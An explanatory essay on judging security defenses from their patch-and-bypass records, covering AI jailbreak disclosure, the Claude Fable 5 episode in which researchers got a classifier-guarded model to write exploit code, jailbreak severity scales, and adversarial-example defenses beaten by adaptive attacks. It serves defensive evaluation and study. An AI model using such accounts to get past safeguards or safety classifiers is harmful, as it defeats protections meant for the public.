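# Reading patch-and-bypass histories as evidence about whether a defense class can work

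## What patch-and-bypass histories are and what they can show

A patch-and-bypass history is a dated record of how attackers got past a defense and what the defenders changed in response. These histories build up over years because most security defenses fail at some point and their makers usually repair them. When someone exploits a flaw in a browser, for example, the vendor releases a fix, and when a spam filter misses a new kind of message, its operator retrains it. Such records exist for operating systems, browsers and email filters, and more recently for the safeguards on AI models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the current pattern in AI, in which researchers keep finding ways around the safeguards and companies can usually fix the ones they hear about.

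People have long disagreed about what repeated patching achieves. Marcus Ranum's essay on the "six dumbest ideas in computer security" became a standard text against finding and patching holes, and Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) answered that the practice is essential. Their disagreement raises a question we can ask about any patch-and-bypass history, which is whether this kind of defense can reach its goal, can only make attacks harder, or will let attackers keep getting through indefinitely.

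### Two invented defenses

Suppose a login system guards an archive. Over 46 months attackers get in ten times, in months 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, 29, 37 and 46. They first exploit a forgotten test account, then a missing length check, then a predictable session key. All ten break-ins have unrelated causes. The owner fixes each flaw, and none recurs.

Now suppose a filter blocks messages containing any phrase on a list. Attackers get past it ten times, once every five months from month 1 to month 46, by saying the same thing in words that aren't on the list. After each bypass, the operator adds the new wording.

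Both defenses have ten bypasses, the same first and last dates, and an average gap of five months. Anyone who only counts will rate them equal. But the gaps in the login system's record have grown from one month to nine, and those in the filter's record have not moved. The filter matches wording while its attackers care about meaning, and that mismatch is as large after the tenth patch as it was before the first. (The login system's owner should not celebrate too early. Widening gaps can also mean that attackers lost interest.)

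### Terms

An *instance* is a particular defense, such as the phrase filter. Its *defense class* includes all defenses that rely on the same mechanism and the same assumption, in this case that harmful messages can be recognized by their wording. A *bypass* is a demonstrated way to achieve what the defense was meant to prevent, and a *patch* is a change the defender makes in response to a known bypass. A *false positive* is a harmless request or message that the defense blocks. False positives belong in the record because the operator could end all bypasses by blocking every message, but would then have no users.

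A *threat model* specifies who attacks, with what access and resources, and what counts as success. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that an attack from outside the stated threat model may be useful research but does not break the defense, because the defense was never claimed to withstand it. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) considers the same event from the side of the victim, for whom the bad outcome has happened even though the defense met all its design goals. Defenders then usually add the missing goal to their list, which implies that meeting the listed goals was never their real aim.

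The two positions suit different questions. One should leave such attacks out when judging whether a published claim survived, but include them, and note which assumption each attacker got around, when judging whether a defense class can protect anything in the world. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories do and Lakatos thought theorems do. On that view, a bypass is a gain when it leads to a narrower, truer claim.

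An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses for image classifiers, adds that the attacker works after the defense is complete, and that if the defender then changes it, an adaptive attack must take the change into account. Every patch therefore calls for a new round of adaptive attacks. Rerunning last year's attacks on this year's version can confirm little more than that the old vulnerabilities are fixed. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that, for language models, prompts from a fixed set never adjust to the defense's responses, whereas an attacker who reads those responses can learn where the defense fails.

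The *attack success rate* can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of forbidden requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely. If a filter lets through 1 attempt in 100, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts at each forbidden request, the rate is 1% of attempts but 63% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing attack success rates that aren't comparable.

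Many entries in the newer records come from *red-teaming*, which here means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of the field, uses the term more broadly for structured testing that looks for any kind of flaw, including unforeseen behavior.

### A verdict needs a goal

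Whether a defense class "can work" depends on its goal, so the goal has to be stated first. The strictest goal is to stop every attack. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack gets through, but in practice can only report that serious attempts have failed.

A more modest goal is to make attacks unprofitable. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, and judged them by comparing the market price of a solved puzzle with the value of what it protects. They found prices as low as a dollar per thousand. At that price, a CAPTCHA deters only those for whom an account is worth less than a tenth of a cent.

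The goal may instead be to delay attackers until a better defense arrives, or to remove them soon after they get in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who can pay to find flaws before attackers do or to repair faster afterwards. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten compromises without making them any less likely. In such cases, faster repair helps a defender who wants compromises to be short but not one who wants to prevent them entirely.

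Defenders also change their goals. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* acknowledges that the Firefox team had long thought it unrealistic to bring exploits to zero, and had aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. In April 2026, after an AI model had helped the team find 271 vulnerabilities for a single release, it declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could win decisively. A new bypass that costs millions would be consistent with the old goal, but under the new one it would be a defect that defenders still had to find.

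### Three verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Patches are removing the causes of bypasses, so that few or none will remain | Causes do not return, and the gaps between bypasses widen although attackers try as hard as before |
| Rising cost | Bypasses continue, but each takes more money, time or skill than the last | Skilled attackers still succeed, and their hours or bills climb from version to version |
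| No convergence | Bypasses continue at no lasting increase in cost to the attacker | New bypasses share the cause of old ones and follow each patch at about the same effort |

Majumdar and Chavan work out conditions under which elimination is certain. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding each attack that is still open. Suppose also that defenders repair whatever they find and later updates never undo a repair. The probability that a given attack survives t rounds is then at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the probability that any attack survives is at most N times that. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of discovery per round, 231 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that none is left, which would take about four and a half years at one round a week.

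Each of those assumptions can fail. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) endorses Mozilla's optimism provided that defenders can patch and get the patches to users quickly, since a hole stays open until the patch reaches the user. For AI systems, the assumption that N is finite is more likely to fail, because longer conversations and newly attached tools keep making new attacks possible. In the model, if the supply of attacks is endless, defenders can eventually close each attack and still have some attack open at every moment. The operator of the phrase filter is in that position. Every patch has blocked the reported wording, but the filter is no closer to stopping every attack.

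Real records are harder to classify than invented ones. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, followed the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence that reports of its oldest flaws were becoming less frequent. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. *Software Security Economics* examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for the related server Tomcat, and found no evidence that fix rates decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox and concluded that both had become less vulnerable.

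Some of this conflict is only apparent. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate, but a short or noisy record would produce that result even if flaws were slowly running out. The fix counts have a different weakness, because for Mozilla and Tomcat the number of people committing fixes moved in proportion to the number of fixes. A steady flow of fixes may therefore reflect steady staffing as much as a steady supply of flaws. The longer studies deserve more weight on whether these programs improved, though none of the four shows how close to zero the rate will fall.

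The clearest recent example of bypasses taking more effort to find comes from AI. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But experts needed forty times as long to find one for biological misuse in the later of two models released six months apart.

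Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, had read the jailbreak record as showing almost no convergence. New attacks took so few resources that bloggers could maintain working ones, while defenses took substantial effort and generalized poorly. A defender cannot stay ahead under those conditions. Both readings can be right, because AISI reports the rise only for certain models and certain categories of request. Even for a single model, the verdict may differ between the kinds of request it refuses.

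The value of a verdict again depends on the defender's goal. If bypasses keep appearing but get harder, the defense has failed for a defender who must stop every attack, but it may have fully succeeded for one whose attackers are after money. Even a history that shows no convergence can be tolerable where delaying attacks is enough and patches come quickly.

### How far one event should move belief

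A single bypass rarely settles the matter, but it should shift belief by an amount that one can work out. Take two hypotheses, that the defense class can meet its stated goal and that it cannot, and start at even odds. The defender ships a patch, and within a week somebody bypasses it. Suppose that this happens with probability 0.9 if the class cannot meet its goal and 0.3 if it can, since a sound class has clumsy instances too. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it can:

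(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

Belief that the class can work falls from 50% to 25%. The inputs are illustrative, and only their one-to-three ratio affects the result.

A second quick bypass would cut belief to 10% if it were new evidence, but often it isn't. Once two or three rewordings have shown that the phrase filter's patches don't fix the underlying cause, the next seven add little evidence.

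Quiet periods need more care. On the same numbers, a patch that survives its first week should raise belief from 50% to 87.5%, which looks far too high. The calculation assumes that somebody competent attacks every week. If serious attackers turn up in only half of the weeks, the probabilities of a bypass drop to 0.45 and 0.15. A bypass still lowers belief to 25%, because the ratio is the same, but a quiet week now raises it only to 61%. If nobody attacks, a quiet week provides no evidence. Herley argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. That is right about proof, but a long quiet period under heavy attack is still some evidence of security.

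How much a bypass should change belief also depends on the defense's goal. If the goal was to put attacks beyond the means of ordinary criminals, and the bypass took a well-funded laboratory a week of full-time work, then the bypass was about as likely whether or not the defense class can work, and belief that it can should stay near 50%.

### Five histories and the questions to put to them

Five long public records supply most of the evidence on how these patterns play out.

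- Adversarial examples are inputs, often images, that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system misreads them. The defenses protect the system's judgment against people with something to slip past it, such as malware or a banned picture, though most of the published attackers are researchers testing one another's claims.
- Browser sandboxing shuts each website into a process of its own, to protect the rest of the user's computer. The attackers run or hijack websites, and typically have to combine a flaw in the code that draws the page with a flaw in the sandbox.
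- CAPTCHAs protect free accounts and comment forms from bulk abuse. They face spammers and other businesses that want such accounts by the thousand.
- Spam filters protect mailboxes from unwanted bulk mail. Their opponents are senders who can vary a message cheaply, while the filter has to recognize each variant.
- Safeguards on deployed AI models are there to withhold harmful help, for instance with biological weapons. They face anyone with access to the model, from bored hobbyists to determined criminals, as well as the red-teamers who supply much of the record.

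Anyone judging a defense class from a record like these has nine questions to answer:

1. What was the defense supposed to achieve, and against whom?
2. How complete is the record, and which bypasses would never have reached it?
3. Do the bypasses share a cause?
4. Do the patches remove whole kinds of flaw, or only the reported cases?
5. Does the assumption behind the defense still hold?
6. How much leakage can the defender bear, and how many false positives?
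7. Are bypasses getting more expensive for a capable attacker?
8. After a run of failed attacks, how many bypasses could remain?
9. Does any proof support or contradict what the history suggests?

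## Collecting the record and allowing for what was never disclosed

No archive holds a complete patch-and-bypass history. Researchers have to assemble one from documents written for other purposes, and each kind of document leaves out something different.

Software has the best records. The CERT Coordination Center, at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports of flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how it coordinates repairs between vendors and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. Vulnerability databases list flaws with dates and affected versions, but seldom how long the finder worked. Companies that run bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports, may learn more about the effort involved but often keep that information private. Re-evaluation papers, in which researchers attack others' published defenses, usually describe the attacker's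 access precisely, though many of those defenses never protected a real product. AI models also have system cards, which companies publish to describe a new model and its tests, and incident reports, which cover the bypasses that caused trouble.

Jailbreaks have no established equivalent of the CERT center. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report them as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Someone compiling a log can record a date for that bypass but not for any patch.

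### What to log

Eight facts about each bypass are worth writing down:

- the date of discovery, and the date of publication if it differs
- the attacker's access, from ordinary use of the product to knowledge of its internal workings
- the effort, in hours, money and attempts, with the failed attempts included
- the scope, meaning how many kinds of forbidden result the bypass makes available
- the cause, meaning the mistake or false assumption that let the attacker through
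- the patch, with its date and the name of whoever checked it
- the patch's cost to legitimate users, such as extra false positives or lost features
- the time to the next bypass, counting only periods when people could attack.

Some details of a patch-and-bypass history will be unknown, and the entry should say so. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The entry should therefore list the fix as unverified instead of marking the bypass "fixed".

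### Failed attacks, launch crowds and selective reports

A researcher who spends a month trying to bypass a filter and fails usually has nothing to publish. The public record therefore shows successful bypasses but not the number of attempts, so ten bypasses from twenty serious attempts look the same as ten from two thousand. Companies occasionally disclose the number of attempts. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic reported 198,000 red-teaming attempts on one version of its defenses. The log should include such campaigns even if they find no bypasses.

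Testers' attention also varies over time. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes the claims and disputes that follow a model launch as having become as predictable as the launches. If testers crowd in at the start and then move on, the gaps between bypasses will widen even if the defense hasn't improved, so the log should record how much testing the model was exposed to as well as how much time passed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it on June 12 and brought it back on July 1, and the days when it was unavailable should not count as a quiet period.

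Vendors also choose what to report. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that testers had found no universal jailbreak, but CyberScoop noted that the company did not say whether they had found partial ones. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Both statements can be true even if there were lesser bypasses that Anthropic did not report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reputation to protect.

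Outside testing can make up for some of what was never disclosed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a test of four frontier models under the same attacks and conditions. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. Developers had usually compared each model only with its own predecessor, so their comparisons could not have revealed this difference between models.

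### How long secrets last

Attackers have good reason to keep a bypass to themselves, since it loses its value once the defender knows of it. Contracts can have the same effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programs for biological, chemical and similar jailbreaks forbid participants to disclose findings without consent, and that Anthropic's ban covers even the ones it has fixed. (Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks is more open.)

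The best measurements of how long flaws stay secret come from software. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 flaws that a private research group had found and exploited between 2002 and 2016. They checked which had since become public and estimated lifespans with survival analysis, a method from medicine that can account for flaws that are still secret, just as it accounts for patients who are still alive. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile.

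Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris worked from public records instead. In *Taking Stock* (2017), they searched more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for flaws that more than one party had reported independently. They estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year, about three times the RAND figure.

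Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could observe. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if the second finder went public, and their research group may have held flaws that were unusually hard to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied products that many people search at once, often with similar tools, which makes rediscovery more likely. Their method also misses some rediscoveries, because nobody reports a flaw again after the vendor has fixed it. The lower rate is the better guide to which flaws a skilled and secretive attacker can keep to themselves, and the higher rate is the better guide to what bounty hunters will find in a heavily tested product. At either rate, at least 80% of known flaws go a year without a second finder coming forward.

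Long secrecy also makes recent versions look safer than they are. If attackers secretly found 20 flaws in every new version of a product as soon as it came out, then on RAND's figures 15 of the flaws in a version from nine and a half years ago would now be public, but only 5 of those in a version from eighteen months ago. The public count would be two-thirds lower for the newer version, even though attackers had found just as many flaws in it. The most recent part of a record should therefore carry less weight than the older parts.

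Jailbreaks may stay secret for less time than browser exploits, because every jailbreak of a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, whereas someone can exploit a browser flaw without ever contacting the browser's maker. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. But a technique made for one model can also work on later ones. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for jailbreaks, reported that eleven from its existing catalog worked on Fable 5 within hours of launch.

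### One entry in full: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with *safety classifiers*, separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block what they classify as harmful.

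Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the researchers' report. On June 12, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic received a call giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. An export-control order followed that afternoon and barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

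Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what the researchers had achieved. Anthropic called the finding narrow. It later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The administration described a much more serious problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied that Amodei had refused.

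*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, fell between the two. It described the extracted information as apparently useful for cyberattacks but the severity as contested.

Anthropic's account has more public evidence behind it, since the company named the models that reproduced the results. Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist who read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request, also supports it. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers made ordinary defensive requests and bypassed nothing. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block included exploit development. The exploit demonstration seems to fall into that category, even if any other model could have produced it.

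The repair took more than one attempt. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the matter. The National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, found Anthropic's changes inadequate, which led to more changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

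| Fact | Entry for the Amazon finding |
|---|---|
| Date | Between June 9 and June 12, 2026 |
| Access | Prompts to the released model; the researchers also tested Mythos 5 |
| Effort | Hours unknown; simple requests, then several manual steps |
| Scope | Narrow according to Anthropic; the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 according to officials |
| Cause | Repairing code and attacking it both require finding its flaws, so the classifiers had trouble separating them |
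| Patch | New classifier, in public use from July 1; CAISI tested it |
| Cost to users | More false positives in coding, rate unknown; almost three weeks without the model |
| Time to next bypass | Unknown; the count starts on July 1 |

The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but programmers got more refusals as a result. Some of those extra refusals may have been temporary, because Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

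### What counts as a bypass

The number of bypasses in Fable 5's first three days depends on the definition. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreaks from that period, but there was at least one bypass if the term covers any output that the classifiers should have blocked. 0DIN counted eleven and calls that a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short, but it is in the jailbreak business and so has reason to count generously.

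Much of the difficulty comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Amodei made a similar argument in calls with officials, telling them the finding was not a jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

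If a bypass must give the attacker what the defense was meant to prevent, finding flaws that any model can find does not count, but the exploit demonstration probably does. The safest approach is to log every intrusion with its scope and keep a separate count for each definition. Changing definitions between versions would be the worst mistake. Someone who judged Fable 5 by 0DIN's count and its successor by Anthropic's count of universal jailbreaks could report a fall from eleven to zero even if the safeguards had not changed.

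### Two proposed severity scales

Anthropic and CNAS both responded to the episode by proposing ways to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score four things:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
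- breadth: how many distinct offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum sets a minimum level, which graders may raise if, for instance, no fix is likely soon. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack familiar from common tutorials rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

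CNAS describes four axes without assigning numbers to them. *Universality* ranges from a single request to many requests across several domains. *Depth* ranges from one exchange to long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

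| Scale | Axis | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain | Zero on Anthropic's tests; high on the officials' account |
| Anthropic | Breadth | Above zero, since it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic | Ease of weaponization | High for finding flaws; lower for the steps done by hand |
| Anthropic | Discoverability | High, since public accounts described the technique within days |
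| CNAS | Universality | One domain, cybersecurity; number of requests unclear |
| CNAS | Depth | Unclear |
| CNAS | Unlocks | Low on Anthropic's tests; severe on the officials' account |
| CNAS | Diffusion | A few expert teams at first, then anyone who followed the news |

If Anthropic's tests are right, the episode rates CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and the other three scores no longer apply. If the officials are right, it rates much higher, though the public evidence is too thin to determine a level. CNAS's scale has no such cutoff, so a grader would still record how easily the technique spread. Moussouris opposed the export controls, but she also claimed that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and Anthropic's graders may raise a level for that kind of reason.

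Capability gain also makes the CJS level a poor measure of whether safeguards are improving, because graders compare the jailbreak with the tools available at the time of grading. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A run of falling scores could therefore mean only that other tools have improved. The log should record what the model produced as well as the score.

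Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts how organizations used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to decide what to patch first, although the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. It predicts that jailbreak scores will need context too, such as which systems the model can reach. The same jailbreak is far less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can act on a company's live systems.

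## Checking whether bypasses share a cause: adversarial examples and published language model defenses

Once a log lists a cause for each bypass, the next step is to count the distinct causes. If they are unrelated mistakes, like those in the archive's login system, patching can eventually fix them all. If the bypasses share a cause, as the phrase filter's did, the defenders need to know whether it lies in the mechanism they rely on or in something they could change. Adversarial examples suit this check because researchers have spent over a decade publishing defenses, breaking one another's, and explaining in print why they failed.

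### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually in a way a person would barely notice, so that an image classifier puts it in the wrong category, such as "truck" instead of "cat". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found an adversarial example for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They had expected a good network to tolerate tiny changes, since these don't change what a picture shows. Random noise did much less damage than tailored changes. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left half of them correctly classified, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified.

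Many of these examples also fooled networks the team had trained separately on different pictures, so the weakness was not limited to one network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear way networks respond to their inputs, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up to a large effect.

Much of the later record comes from tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object. Under the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and its defense, and can change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack.

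### Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2017

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training a second network on the graded outputs of the first ("90% dog, 8% cat") instead of on plain labels. They reported that this cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also withstood a second published attack.

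Neither attack accounted for distillation. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of images, as reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). By August they had three new attacks, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), that succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks.

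The cause involves the classifier's gradient, which shows, for each color value in a picture, whether a small increase would make an error more or less likely. Standard attacks work by following this gradient. Distillation had shrunk the gradients by a factor of about 10³⁰, so the older attacks could not use them, but the adversarial examples still existed. Papernot and colleagues had themselves reported this shrinkage to explain why their defense worked so well.

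*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could now evade defensive distillation and patched it with a variant meant to fix two ways it had failed. The paper noted that other defenses also masked their gradients.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

*Static* testing checks a defense only against a fixed list of existing attacks. Distillation passed static tests and failed the first adaptive one. To find out how common this was, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods meant to detect and reject adversarial examples. Some used a second neural network as the detector, and others used statistical tests, blurring or randomness.

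Each detector faced up to three attackers: one that didn't know the detector existed, one that knew its design but had no access to the trained detector, and one that knew everything about it. A detector that added an "adversarial" category caught 98.5% of the digits altered by the unaware attacker. The fully informed attacker succeeded on every digit, with changes only 10% larger than the unaware attacker's. On CIFAR-10, the fully informed attacker beat all ten methods with changes too small to see.

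The detectors used different techniques, but all relied on the assumption that adversarial examples are inherently different from natural pictures. One detector measured how typical a picture looked of its assigned category. On CIFAR-10, it rated the adversarial version as more typical than the original 80% of the time. The other detectors relied on signs left by particular attacks, and an attacker who knew about those signs could avoid them.

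One method, which switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same, did noticeably better than the rest. It forced the informed attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10. People still couldn't see these changes, but Carlini and Wagner thought randomness was the most promising direction for further work.

### Seven defenses with one flaw

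In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner turned to defenses from a single conference, ICLR 2018. They took the nine that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine had the same flaw, which the paper named *obfuscated gradients*. A defense obfuscates its gradients when its design denies the attacker a usable gradient without removing the adversarial examples. This can happen in three ways:

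- the gradient is missing or wrong, for instance because the defense rounds its inputs
- the gradient is random, because the defense behaves differently on every run
- the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control, because the input passes through many rounds of computation.

New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh in part. In one case, the inventors had measured 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. The stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero. Another defense converted each color value into a coarse code. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The new attack cut that to 30%, which was lower than the same kind of training achieved without the code.

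With the one-to-three ratio from the earlier example, seven such failures would lower a 50% belief that a defense class can work to about 0.05% if they were independent, but only to 25% if they were one failure repeated seven times. Either figure can be right, depending on the class. Hiding gradients almost certainly cannot work as a defense, because every failure was a test of that mechanism. The failures are much weaker evidence about defenses against adversarial examples in general, since most of the possible mechanisms were not tested.

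The 2018 paper also listed five warning signs of the flaw. One is that an attacker who may change a picture without limit still fails on some pictures, which should be impossible and suggests that the attack is broken. Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was genuine. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defenses hide their gradients without showing the usual signs. A defense can therefore pass the checklist and still have the flaw, just as it can resist every known attack and still fail against a new one.

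### Thirteen defenses whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defenses had been tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defenses, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and got past all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. They sent their results to the defenses' inventors. All but one group replied, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

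This time the defenses shared weak testing rather than a single flaw that explained the results, and no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. Many inventors had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without working out how to tailor it to their own, even though the tools for a better test already existed.

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, does belong with the earlier seven. It was designed to deny attackers useful gradients and was published in 2020, two years after the conference study had explained why that approach fails. Under the new attack, one model's robust accuracy was 0.16%.

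### What survived: adversarial training

The two defenses that came through the 2018 re-test with their claims intact were both forms of *adversarial training*. The more successful version, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, has two alternating steps. For each training picture, the defender first searches for the permitted change that does most to make the current network err, and then adjusts the network to classify the altered picture correctly. In mathematical terms, the defender picks the network settings θ that minimize the average of the *worst* loss an attacker can cause:

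min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. The defense hides nothing, so standard attacks run normally against it but succeed less often.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such defenses with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a score if someone finds a better attack. Its records for CIFAR-10 under the 8-step threat model are:

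| Year of entry | Best robust accuracy so far | Same model's accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

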